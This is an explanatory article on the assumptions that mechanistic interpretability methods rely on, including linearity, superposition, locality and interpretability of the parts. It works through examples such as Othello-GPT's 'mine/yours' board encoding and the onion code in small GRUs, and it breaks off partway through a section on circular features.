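# The assumptions that decomposition-based interpretability methods share, and what would refute them

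## What decomposition methods assume about neural networks

A neural network computes its output using millions or billions of numbers called weights, which an automatic training process adjusts until the outputs are good enough. Nobody writes down the steps that lead from input to output, and reading the weights does not reveal them. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover those steps by examining the network's internals. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, contrast it with behavioural testing, which records only the network's inputs and outputs.

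Most methods in the field split the network into parts, study the parts one at a time, and build up an account of the whole. Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, compare this with the way biologists break a phenomenon into sub-functions and then assign each one to a place in the organism. Whether a neural network can be divided as neatly as a body is an empirical question, and researchers often leave their assumptions about it unstated. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined ten interpretability papers. None had a section stating the assumptions behind its causal claims, and eight offered some measure of success wholly or partly in place of one. Lin and Liu picked the papers by hand and a single coder read them, so these counts can't be generalized to the whole field, though the ten include several of its best-known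 works.

### Layers, activations and the residual stream

The networks at issue are mostly transformers, the architecture behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a score. At each token position, the model holds a vector (a list of numbers), and each of the model's layers adds something to it in turn. This running total is called the residual stream. An activation is the vector that a network computes at a given layer for a given input. One can picture an activation with $d$ entries as an arrow in a $d$-dimensional space, called the activation space.

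Each layer has two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions: a head working at one token gives a weight to each token it can see, mixes information from those positions according to the weights, and adds the result to the stream. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to every number that comes out, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers in the middle are the neurons. A common choice of nonlinear function is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. If $h_0$ is the vector for the input token, then, leaving normalisation steps aside, the stream after layer $\ell$ is

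$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $\text{Attn}_k$ and $\text{MLP}_k$ stand for what the heads and the MLP of layer $k$ contribute. Because the contributions simply add up, a researcher can take one out, or swap it for another, and let the rest of the network run on.

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity, which makes neurons less natural units of study than they appear. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) reports that attention heads have the same problem and describes whole layers as too coarse. Researchers therefore look for features instead. A feature is a property of the input, or an intermediate quantity, that the network represents anywhere in its activations and may use.

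### Six methods

The linear probe is the oldest and simplest of the methods. A researcher collects activations from one layer, labels each input for some property (such as whether a noun is plural), and trains a linear classifier to predict the label from the activations. The classifier learns a direction $w$ and a threshold, and predicts that an input has the property when the dot product $w \cdot h$ with its activation vector $h$ is above the threshold. A good probe shows that one can read the property from the activations, but it cannot show whether the network uses the property to produce its output.

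A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to a model's activations while it runs, to change its behaviour without changing its weights. One way to get such a direction is to subtract the average activation on one set of inputs from the average on a contrasting set.

Probes and steering vectors both need a person to name the property in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a small two-layer network that learns to rebuild activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. The entries of the dictionary are its latents, each one a candidate feature. For an activation $h$, latent $i$ takes the value

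$$f_i(h) = \text{ReLU}(e_i \cdot h + c_i)$$

and the rebuilt activation is $\hat h = b + \sum_i f_i(h)\, d_i$, where $d_i$ is the direction that belongs to latent $i$, and $e_i$, $c_i$ and $b$ are further learned numbers. Training minimises

$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(h)\,\lVert d_i \rVert$$

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, the second penalizes using many latents at once, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three of these dictionaries on the middle layer of Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had about 34 million latents. In all three, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary were never active in a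 sample of ten million tokens.

A transcoder has the same design as an SAE, but it learns to predict the output of a layer's MLP from its input. It therefore approximates a step of computation, whereas an SAE describes a state. Crosscoders, a related design, can reconstruct the activations of many layers at once.

Circuit analysis starts from the network's own components. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) treats the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP layers and whose edges are the connections between them. A circuit is a subset of this graph that is proposed to carry out some task. To test a proposed circuit, researchers replace the values on every edge outside it. Zero ablation replaces them with zeros, and activation patching replaces them with the values the same edges carried on another input. For example, suppose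 a prompt says that a war lasted "from the year 1973 to the year 19", which a sensible model would complete with a number above 73. The researcher first runs the model on the same prompt with 1901 in place of 1973 and saves the activations, then runs it on the 1973 prompt while giving every edge outside the circuit its saved 1901 value. If the model still continues with a number above 73, the circuit carries the information about the start year by itself.

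Finally, weight decomposition splits a network's weights rather than its activations. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) look for pieces that add up to the original weights. On any one input, the model should need only a few of these pieces and should work as before when the others are removed in any combination. They object that SAEs and transcoders replace the network with simpler functions of a different form, which makes it hard to relate the resulting explanation to the weights that do the computing.

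### Linear representation

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call a representation linear if every feature $i$ has a direction $W_i$ of its own and the activation is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature:

$$h = x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + \dots$$

The strengths $x_i$ can depend on the input in any way, however complicated, but the activation must be a linear function of the strengths. If it is, projecting onto a feature's direction measures the feature, as a probe does, and adding the direction strengthens it, as steering does. One reason to expect networks to work like this is that a layer typically begins by multiplying its input by a matrix, so a neuron can pick out a feature in a single step if and only if the feature lies along a direction.

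The linear representation hypothesis has a strong form, in which every feature that a network uses is a direction in activation space, and a weak form, in which some features are. Lewis Smith drew this distinction in a 2024 essay, where he pointed out that the usual wording of the hypothesis leaves open which form is meant. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) adopts his distinction.

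A single feature that a network demonstrably uses, but that does not lie along a direction, would contradict the strong form. Lee and colleagues list several published candidates. The weak form is much harder to contradict because one success satisfies it, however many failures there are. Results from one model also may not carry over to the activation space of another. Lee and colleagues therefore argue that a claim of linearity is testable only once it specifies the model, layer, feature and data. They illustrate the problem with GloVe, an early system that turned words into vectors. Simple vector addition correctly answered 75% of one set of analogy puzzles, such as "man is to woman as king is to what?", but less than 30% of a larger set.

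### Sparse features in superposition

A space of $d$ dimensions has at most $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model plausibly needs far more features than that. In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular. This assumption is paired with sparsity, the assumption that only a few features are active on any one input.

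Elhage and colleagues studied this in tiny networks that squeeze a list of feature strengths $x$ into fewer dimensions, $h = Wx$, and then try to recover it as $\text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$. The case of three features in two dimensions is small enough to do by hand. Give each feature an arrow of length 1, with the arrows 120 degrees apart:

$$W_1 = (1,\,0), \quad W_2 = \left(-\tfrac12,\, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \quad W_3 = \left(-\tfrac12,\, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

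The dot product of any two of the arrows is the cosine of 120 degrees, or −½. To simplify the arithmetic, let each feature be either off (0) or on (1), and let $b$ be zero. The network adds the arrows of the features that are on, then reads each feature back by taking the dot product of the sum with that feature's arrow.

| Features on | Activation | Readings of features 1, 2, 3 | After the ReLU | Squared error |
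|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | (1, 0) | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (½, √3/2) | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 | ½ |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 3 |

The two values of −½ in the top row are interference from feature 1, which changes the readings of features 2 and 3 even though neither is present. Because the interference is negative here, the ReLU sets it to zero and recovery is perfect. When two features are on, each is recovered at half strength. When all three are on, the arrows cancel, and the activation is the same as for an input with no features.

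So everything depends on how often features coincide. Suppose each is on with probability $p$, independently of the others. The expected squared error of the triangle is

$$3p^2(1-p)\cdot\tfrac12 + 3p^3 = \tfrac32\,p^2(1+p)$$

The alternative is to give features 1 and 2 perpendicular axes and drop feature 3. The best guess for the missing feature is then the constant $p$, which gives a loss of $p(1-p)$. At $p = 0.05$, the loss is about 0.004 for the triangle and 0.0475 for the perpendicular layout, about twelve times as much. At $p = ½$, the triangle is worse, with a loss of 0.56 against 0.25. The two losses are equal at $p = 1/3$. Sparsity makes interference tolerable because, for rare features, the loss from collisions is roughly proportional to $p^2$, while the loss from leaving a feature out is roughly proportional to $p$.

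The networks that Elhage and colleagues trained showed the same tradeoff. With five features and two dimensions, a network represented only the two most important features when features were dense. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. The overlaps can be far smaller than one half in spaces with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

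Superposition would be called into question if a layer used no more features than it has dimensions, or if ordinary inputs activated a large share of the features at once. Both are hard to establish because they require counting features, and Sharkey and colleagues concede that the field has no satisfying formal definition of a feature. Polysemantic neurons, the evidence people cite most often for superposition, are weaker support than they seem. Barez and colleagues point to a 2024 result by Lecomte and colleagues, who showed that such neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for every feature to have its own.

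### Locality

Locality is the assumption that a small, identifiable part of the network does a given computation. Shi and colleagues turned this assumption into three statistical tests for circuits. The circuit alone should do the task as well as the full model, the performance of what remains when the circuit is removed should be statistically independent of the full model's performance, and the circuit should contain no superfluous edges. They applied the tests to six circuits from the literature. Two synthetic circuits, hard-coded into their models, passed all three tests. Of the four circuits that researchers had discovered in trained transformers, one passed two tests, one passed a single test and two passed none, although all four were far better than random subsets of the network.

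A failed test is evidence against the proposed circuit, but only indirect evidence against locality. The researchers may have drawn the circuit's boundary in the wrong place; in two of the circuits, Shi and colleagues could delete a fifth of the edges with little effect. To contradict locality itself, researchers would have to find that no small part of the network is enough to perform the task, or that performance falls in proportion to how much they remove, regardless of which pieces they choose.

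*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that the usual procedure for finding circuits also makes a narrower assumption, that the model handles every example of a task with the same circuit. A researcher gathers examples of the task, averages the importance of each connection over all of them, and gets one circuit. If the model handles half the examples in one way and half in another, the procedure still returns only one circuit.

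### How the assumptions come apart

Any of these assumptions could logically be false while the others hold, but researchers often adopt them together. Templeton and colleagues, for instance, present dictionary learning as the natural approach for anyone who accepts both linearity and superposition.

Linearity, superposition and locality are separate assumptions. Two features on perpendicular axes, both always active, are linear without being sparse or in superposition. Conversely, a single neuron could record which of a hundred cities a text is about, with the value 1 for the first city, 2 for the second and so on up to 100. A hundred rarely active features would then share one dimension, but no city would have its own direction. (Elhage and colleagues define superposition as a kind of linear representation, so this neuron would not count as an example under their definition. The claim that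 is independent of linearity is that many sparse features share a small space.) Features could also be linear without being local, if each had its own direction but every attention head contributed a small part to writing it. Or one MLP layer could do all of a model's clock arithmetic on hours laid out around a circle, which would be local but a counterexample to strong linearity.

A further assumption, often unstated, is that each part has a meaning people can understand. The other three assumptions don't imply this, since a network could be linear, sparse and local throughout and still decompose into parts that no one understands. Elhage and colleagues considered defining features as properties that humans understand, but hesitated because a model like AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, might use a chemical regularity that no chemist has yet described. Barez and colleagues likewise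 define a concept as a reusable unit of information that need not have a natural description in human terms.

An SAE's training objective rewards only reconstruction and sparsity, and the pressure for sparsity can make latents less meaningful. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a latent that responds to words beginning with "e", except "elephant", because the dictionary has a separate latent for elephants and activating one latent incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than activating two. Researchers therefore need separate evidence that latents are meaningful. Templeton and colleagues looked for it by having another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate from 0 to 3 how well a feature's description fitted the text that activated it. A decomposition would fail to be meaningful if many of its parts clearly affected the output but nobody could write descriptions that predicted when they activated.

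### Which method needs which assumption

| Method | Linear representation | Sparse features in superposition | Locality | Parts that people can understand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Required, for the probed property only | Not needed | Not needed to read a property; required to say which part of the network uses it | Not needed; a person supplies the label |
| Steering vector | Required approximately, for the steered concept only | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed; a person supplies the label |
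| Sparse autoencoder | Required for each feature it is to recover; strong form required for a complete inventory | Sparsity required; superposition helpful | Not needed | Required to use the dictionary as an explanation |
| Transcoder | Required, as for the sparse autoencoder | Sparsity required; superposition helpful | Helpful; required for tracing circuits through it | Required to use the latents as an explanation |
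| Circuit analysis by patching | Not needed for whole components; required for patching single directions | Not needed | Required | Helpful; required only for the final description |
| Weight decomposition | Helpful | Sparse use of the pieces required; superposition not needed | Required, though not in terms of heads or layers | Helpful; required only for the final description |

Some of these entries are judgement calls. Steering assumes little because, as Seet and colleagues argue, it only has to push activations a short way, and a straight line may approximate a curved arrangement well enough over that distance. The double entry for probes follows Lin and Liu. Researchers sometimes ablate the neurons or directions that a probe picks out, see no change in behaviour, and infer that the network does not use the property. But they would see the same result if the network stored the property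 in many places and the ablation reached only some of them.

An SAE can work without superposition, which only helps explain why the dictionary should be larger than the layer. Barez and colleagues note that dictionary methods can find interpretable features where there is no superposition. However, an SAE does assume that the network's own features are sparse. The penalty in the training objective will produce sparse latents whether or not this is true, so if those features are dense, the dictionary describes something other than the network.

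Weight decomposition is the hardest row to fill in because its basic pieces are matrices that each read from one direction and write to one direction, which suits linear features, but several pieces can join to form a mechanism with more dimensions. In the triangle example, the pieces are easy to see. For toy networks of this type, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) identifies them with the columns of $W$, one for each feature. When only feature 1 is on, deleting the other two columns leaves the output unchanged. The method does need some version of locality. Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a typical network does not use all its mechanisms equally on every input, and say that without such modularity there would be no separable functional units to find. These units need not be attention heads. In the language model they decomposed, the pieces of the attention layers typically spanned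 several heads, so a computation that looks scattered when heads are patched one by one could still be local in terms of these pieces.

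## Othello and sequence copying: when a nonlinear finding refutes linearity

Two well-known proposed counterexamples to the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis come from small networks trained on toy tasks. The first, found in a transformer trained on the board game Othello, turned out to be a linear feature that had been mislabeled. The second, found in a recurrent network trained to copy sequences, has held up.

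### The Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A new disc turns over any line of enemy discs caught between it and another disc of its own colour, so one move can change tiles far away. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next legal move from the moves so far. The training data were 20 million games of random legal moves, with each move represented by a token naming a tile. Nothing in the data described the board or the rules. The network's top choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorised games can't explain this, because a network trained without the games that began with one particular opening move, out of the four possible, still had an error rate of 0.02%.

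Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each tile as empty, black or white from an activation. Linear probes misclassified at least 20% of tiles at every layer, not much better than the 27% on a network with random weights. Probes with a hidden layer of ReLU neurons misclassified as few as 1.7%. On the random network these nonlinear probes did almost as badly as the linear ones, so they were not simply computing the board from the list of moves.

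To test whether the network used this information, the researchers adjusted its activations in small steps until the probe's output showed a board with one disc flipped. They then continued the network's computation and compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. On a benchmark of 1,000 positions, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.7 without the adjustment. The network seemed to have formed and used a representation of the board that only a nonlinear probe could decode.

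### Mine and yours

The clue that changed this picture was a layer 5 neuron that Nanda describes in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*. It fired on odd-numbered moves when tile D1 was white and E2 was black, and on even-numbered moves when the colours were reversed. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both sides, and the legal moves for black become the legal moves for white if every disc changes colour. So a disc's colour matters for the prediction only because it shows whether the disc belongs to the player about to move.

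*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) tested this by relabelling the tiles. Linear probes for black, white and empty scored between 62% and 75%, depending on the layer. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and empty scored between 91% and 99.6%, and at every layer they scored higher than even the nonlinear probes for colour.

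A little algebra shows why the label makes such a difference. For an occupied tile, let $m$ be 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let $t$ be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black exactly when $m$ and $t$ are equal. Suppose the activation holds $m$ and $t$ along two directions. A linear probe for colour then computes $\alpha m + \beta t + \gamma$, which must be positive for black and negative for white:

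$$\alpha + \beta + \gamma > 0, \qquad -\alpha - \beta + \gamma > 0$$
$$\alpha - \beta + \gamma < 0, \qquad -\alpha + \beta + \gamma < 0$$

Adding the two inequalities in the top line gives $\gamma > 0$, and adding the two in the bottom line gives $\gamma < 0$, so no linear probe can get all four cases right. A nonlinear probe needs only two neurons, because $\text{ReLU}(m+t) + \text{ReLU}(-m-t) - 1$ equals 1 when $m$ and $t$ agree and −1 when they differ.

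Nanda suspects that the nonlinear probes had learned this calculation, and the results are consistent with that guess. About 53% of tiles in the data were occupied, so a probe that identified every empty tile and assigned colours to the rest at random would score about 73.5%, close to the 75% at which the linear colour probes levelled off. A linear colour probe trained only on odd-numbered moves, when black always plays, was almost perfect. It also worked reasonably well on even-numbered moves once Nanda swapped its predicted colours.

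The new directions also made the network's behaviour much easier to change. By adding a "mine" or "yours" vector to the residual stream at each layer, Nanda and colleagues reduced the average number of errors on the same benchmark to 0.10, slightly better than the elaborate nonlinear edits. For erasing a disc, vector addition averaged 0.02 errors and the nonlinear method averaged 0.11.

The original edits worked despite the wrong label because they left the side to move unchanged. With $t$ fixed, changing a disc's colour and changing its owner are the same edit. The edits' success was good evidence that the network used the board, but it could not show whether the network encoded discs by colour or by owner.

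According to Nanda, Chris Olah, a co-author of *Toy Models of Superposition*, had predicted in advance that the nonlinear probe was computing something from an underlying linear code, so it would be unfair to call the relabelling an after-the-fact excuse. Martin Wattenberg, an author of both Othello papers, had expected a truly nonlinear code. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) independently reports a linear code for "my piece", even in a single-layer version of the network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) recovered the board layout from seven language models trained on the game, with up to 99% accuracy. Their result supports the existence of the board representation more than its linearity, which they did not set out to test.

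However, the linear board does not explain everything the network does. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Editing the board still worked in these late positions, with 0.11 errors compared with 2.0 without an edit. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has several circuits for the task, some of which do not need the whole board.

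### The onion code

A recurrent network reads its input one token at a time and keeps everything it has stored in a single vector, the hidden state. In a gated recurrent unit (GRU), the state after token $t$ is

$$h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot u_t$$

where $u_t$ is new content computed from the token and the old state, $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and the entries of $z_t$, called gates, lie between 0 and 1. A gate near 1 overwrites its entry of the state, and a gate near 0 preserves it.

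Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained GRUs to repeat sequences of up to nine symbols drawn at random from a set of thirty. The network reads the sequence, then a marker, then outputs the symbols in order, receiving each output as its next input. The whole sequence therefore has to pass through one hidden state. Networks with a 48-entry hidden state repeated 95% of sequences perfectly, those with 64 entries repeated 97%, and those with 128 to 1,024 repeated practically all of them.

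The researchers expected a linear code in which each position in the sequence has its own subspace, or set of directions. They looked for one by learning a rotation of the hidden state and an assignment of the rotated coordinates to positions. If the assignment is right, replacing the coordinates for position 3 with those from another sequence should change only the third symbol of the output. This worked in the largest networks and failed completely in the smallest. They then looked for subspaces that each hold a pair of neighbouring symbols, which worked in the middle-sized networks but not in those with hidden size 48 or 64.

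The gates' behavior suggested that the small networks encoded a symbol's position in the magnitude of its representation. In a network with 1,024 entries, different gates closed abruptly at different positions, so each group of entries stopped changing and held a particular symbol. In a network with 64 entries, all the gates closed gradually and together, so the network added each symbol to the same space at a smaller magnitude than the one before.

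Csordás and colleagues built a toy model of this code, in which each symbol has one direction and its strength shrinks by a factor of 0.4 at each position. The sequence *aba* becomes

$$1\cdot E_a + 0.4\, E_b + 0.16\, E_a = 1.16\, E_a + 0.4\, E_b$$

where $E_a$ and $E_b$ are the directions for the two symbols. The stronger one is *a*, so the model outputs *a* and subtracts $1 \cdot E_a$, which leaves $0.16\,E_a + 0.4\,E_b$. Now *b* is stronger. The model outputs *b*, subtracts $0.4\,E_b$, and has only $0.16\,E_a$ left, so it outputs *a*. Peeling off one layer at a time in this way is what earned the code the name "onion". It works for any length, up to the limits of numerical precision, because $0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 + \dots$ never reaches 1, so the earliest remaining symbol always dominates those after it.

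One can see from sequences of three symbols, each *a* or *b*, why a linear probe cannot read the second symbol:

| Sequence | aaa | aab | aba | abb | baa | bab | bba | bbb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of *b* | 0 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 1.16 | 1.40 | 1.56 |
| Second symbol is *b* | no | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes |

The strength of *a* is always 1.56 minus the strength of *b*, so *a* adds no information beyond *b*. A linear probe has to put a single threshold along the middle row, but the correct answer changes three times along that row.

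To test the idea in the trained GRUs, Csordás and colleagues learned a vector for each symbol and a scale $s_j$ for each position $j$, with

$$h' = h + s_j \odot (E_{\text{new}} - E_{\text{old}}), \qquad s_j = g\gamma^j + \beta j + b$$

where $g$, $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $b$ are learned vectors. This edit should replace the symbol at position $j$ and leave the others alone. The table gives the percentage of successes for each intervention and each probe, by the size of the hidden state.

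| Test | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear swap, one symbol per subspace | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| Linear swap, neighbouring pairs | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Onion edit | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |
| Linear probe | 1 | 1 | 31 | 89 | 97 | 99 |
| MLP probe | 2 | 4 | 55 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Onion probe | 92 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A successful onion edit does not by itself prove that a network uses an onion code, since the edit also works at 1,024 units, where the code is plainly linear. Csordás and colleagues think the edit's many adjustable scales let it approximate the sharper gates of the large networks. The decisive evidence is that the onion edit works at 48 and 64 units while the linear edits fail.

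A control experiment tested whether the linear search was simply too weak for small networks. It used GRUs that did not receive their own outputs as inputs, which makes peeling impossible. At 64 dimensions these networks still learned the task, the linear swap of neighbouring pairs worked 95% of the time, and linear probes scored 89%. The method can therefore find a linear code at that size when there is one. The control cannot rule out a weak search at 48 dimensions, because the network without feedback was noticeably worse at the task itself, so the refutation is firmest at 64.

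The MLP probe's failure is another difference from Othello, where a small nonlinear probe was enough. Reading an onion code in one step is hard even for a nonlinear probe, and a researcher who tried only linear and MLP probes might have concluded that the small networks did not store the sequence.

### Why relabelling does not rescue linearity here

A defender of the strong hypothesis could try redefining the features, as worked for Othello, to be "strength of *a*" and "strength of *b*" instead of "second symbol is *b*". The toy model's state is a sum of fixed directions, each multiplied by a strength, which is what Elhage and colleagues call linear.

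Relabelling the features is consistent, but it moves the nonlinearity into the decoding without eliminating it. Othello-GPT never has to output the colour of a disc, and it only needs to represent each disc as "mine" or "yours" to find a legal move. The copying network, however, has to output the second symbol in second place, and that symbol can be decoded from the strengths only after the first has been removed.

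A sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the toy model's states could in principle reconstruct them perfectly using one latent per symbol, with only a few active at once. It would then score well on both parts of its training objective, reconstruction and sparsity, while having no latent for "*b* in second place". Researchers therefore couldn't tell from good reconstruction that the inventory was incomplete.

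It is unclear how common onion codes are. Csordás and colleagues point out that the code suits only memories that a network reads out in a fixed order, and they did not test LSTMs (another gated recurrent design), state space models or transformers. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), linear probes for the symbol at each position were nearly perfect on simple recurrent networks but less accurate at some positions on GRUs and LSTMs. This is consistent with gates encouraging onion codes, but low probe accuracy alone does not show that a network uses one.

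### Stating the hypothesis so that it can fail

Neither case refutes the weak form of the hypothesis, because its defenders can reply that any counterexample is not one of the features the hypothesis covers. Lee and colleagues object that a claim that can be defended this way is hardly a hypothesis. They also distinguish whether a network forms a linear representation of a feature from whether it uses that representation to produce its output, two questions that researchers often merge.

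Their proposed definition starts by fixing a model $M$, a layer $l$, a distribution of inputs $D$ and a feature, given as a function $y$ whose value $y(x)$ is the correct answer for input $x$. One also chooses a loss $\ell$ that penalises wrong answers and a tolerance $\varepsilon$. With $h(x)$ for the activation at layer $l$, the model linearly represents the feature if there are a matrix $W$ and a vector $b$ such that

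$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\,\ell\big(W h(x) + b,\; y(x)\big)\,\big] \le \varepsilon$$

This covers whether the model forms the representation. To test whether the model uses it, one replaces $h(x)$ with $I(h(x))$, where $I$ is a chosen intervention. The model uses the representation if the output changes as it should when the feature changes.

Let the loss be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so that the expected loss is the probe's error rate, and set $\varepsilon = 0.05$. In the later layers of Othello-GPT, the error rate is about 0.25 for colour and below 0.01 for mine or yours, so the claim about colour fails and the claim about ownership passes. If $D$ contains only odd-numbered moves, colour also passes, even though the model, layer and feature are the same, which is a good reason to include the dataset in the definition. For the GRUs, let $h(x)$ be the hidden state at the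 end of the input and $y(x)$ the full sequence. The error rate is 0.99 when the hidden state has 64 entries and 0.01 when it has 1,024. At 1,024, the linear swap always works, which establishes that the network uses the linear representation. The hypothesis is therefore false of one network and true of another that differs only in size.

The part of the definition about use is less precise. It does not specify how many errors an intervention may leave. It also specifies a single layer, whereas Nanda and colleagues added their vectors at every layer and found that the network changed its predictions only if they intervened on enough layers. Nanda had earlier got the right moves in a few positions by editing the residual stream once, after layer 4, but describes this as the weakest part of the investigation. The definition of use also presupposes a linear representation, so we can use it to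 show that the linear claim failed for the small GRUs, but not that they use an onion code instead.

A definition also doesn't determine which feature to test for. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that computes gravity and has a neuron whose activation equals the squared distance between two objects. The neuron represents distance nonlinearly and squared distance linearly. Newton's law uses the square, so the second description may be more natural. Lee and colleagues' definition at least requires a researcher to choose one description before running the test.

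### Nonlinear codes in pretrained language models

Othello-GPT and the GRUs are toy models, and there is much less evidence from pretrained language models. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, knew of no case in which a pretrained language model used a nonlinear code to store a quantity that affects its output. They classed concepts that need several directions at once, such as the days of the week arranged in a circle, as linear features with more than one dimension.

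Failing to find a linear code doesn't show that a model uses a nonlinear one. Lee and colleagues report, for example, that researchers studying GPT-J and OLMo 7B found linear codes for relations whose two terms often appear together in the training data, such as country and capital, but not for rarer pairings, such as company and chief executive. Nobody has shown what code, if any, the models use for the rarer pairings.

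Some evidence counts against codes based on magnitude. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) compares linear probes trained on ordinary activations, on activations rescaled to length 1, and on the length alone. In the language models tested, rescaling made almost no difference to accuracy, and length alone was close to useless, so those concepts are probably not encoded in an activation's overall length. Rescaling would not remove an onion code, however, because the code depends on the relative strengths of the layers, and dividing $1.16\,E_a + 0.4\,E_b$ by its length does not change their ratio. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) also reports that, in Pythia models with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters, disturbing the direction of activations impairs different abilities than disturbing their length.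 This shows that length plays a role in the computation, but not that any feature is stored in it.

Modern recurrent language models are the natural place to look for onion representations. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) trained SAEs on the recurrent model Mamba and the transformer Pythia, and matched 99.98% of the features in their middle layers. But SAEs can only find directions, and the toy model suggests that the features could match for every symbol even if the SAEs missed the symbols' order.

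*Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, AAAI 2026) makes the most ambitious claim for a nonlinear code. It proposes that networks have a dual encoding, in which the same activations hold both the identity of features and the way they combine. Claflin trained an SAE with 50,000 latents on the middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, then trained a second model to predict what the SAE had missed, using weighted sums of the latents and products of pairs of latents. The second model reduced the reconstruction error by 23%, and training the two models together reduced it by 41%.

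Linear terms account for most of this improvement. In the version trained in two stages, they supplied 95.5% of the correction. For the version trained jointly, Claflin also measured how far the language model's predictions shifted when the reconstruction replaced the real activation. The linear terms alone cut this shift by 50.9% and the nonlinear terms alone by 8.6%. Together they cut it by 51.9%, only one percentage point more than the linear terms alone. An SAE with more latents or better training might have closed much of the gap.

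Claflin's other evidence comes from intervening on one of 7,500 units derived from the product terms, chosen because it responded most strongly to differences in formality and emotion. Changing its value affected formal and casual words differently depending on how emotional they were (p = 0.027), a modest result for a unit picked from so many. The later layers of a transformer are themselves nonlinear, so two features could interact in the output even if layer 16 stored each along its own direction. Claflin could not work out what the unit meant, since the text that activated it most consisted of words like "that" and closing brackets.

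*Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (Kim, 2026) reports a nonlinear feature in Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. But the finding depends on a flexible learned map between activations and features, and a flexible enough map can make even an untrained network appear to carry out an algorithm.

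## Circles and curves: concepts that need more than one direction

Evidence from pretrained language models is much stronger for features that occupy a plane or a small subspace than for nonlinear codes. The best-known example is the days of the week. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days in order around a circle, with Sunday next to Monday, and the months in order around another.

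### When a feature cannot be split

Two directions span a plane, so one could try to describe a circle as two ordinary features. Engels and colleagues therefore needed a test for whether a multidimensional feature is really several smaller ones. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into parts $a$ and $b$ that are either statistically independent, as latitude and longitude roughly are, or never active together, as when each breed of dog has its own axis.

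A circle meets neither condition. Its coordinates, $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$, are not independent, because when the first is 1 the second must be 0. Rotating the axes doesn't help, because a rotated circle is the same circle. Both coordinates are also nonzero almost everywhere.

Real activations are noisy, so Engels and colleagues replaced the two conditions with scores:

$$S(f) = \min_{\text{rotations}} I(a;b), \qquad M_\epsilon(f) = \max_{v,\,c}\; P\Big(|v\cdot f + c| < \epsilon\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(v\cdot f + c)^2]}\Big)$$

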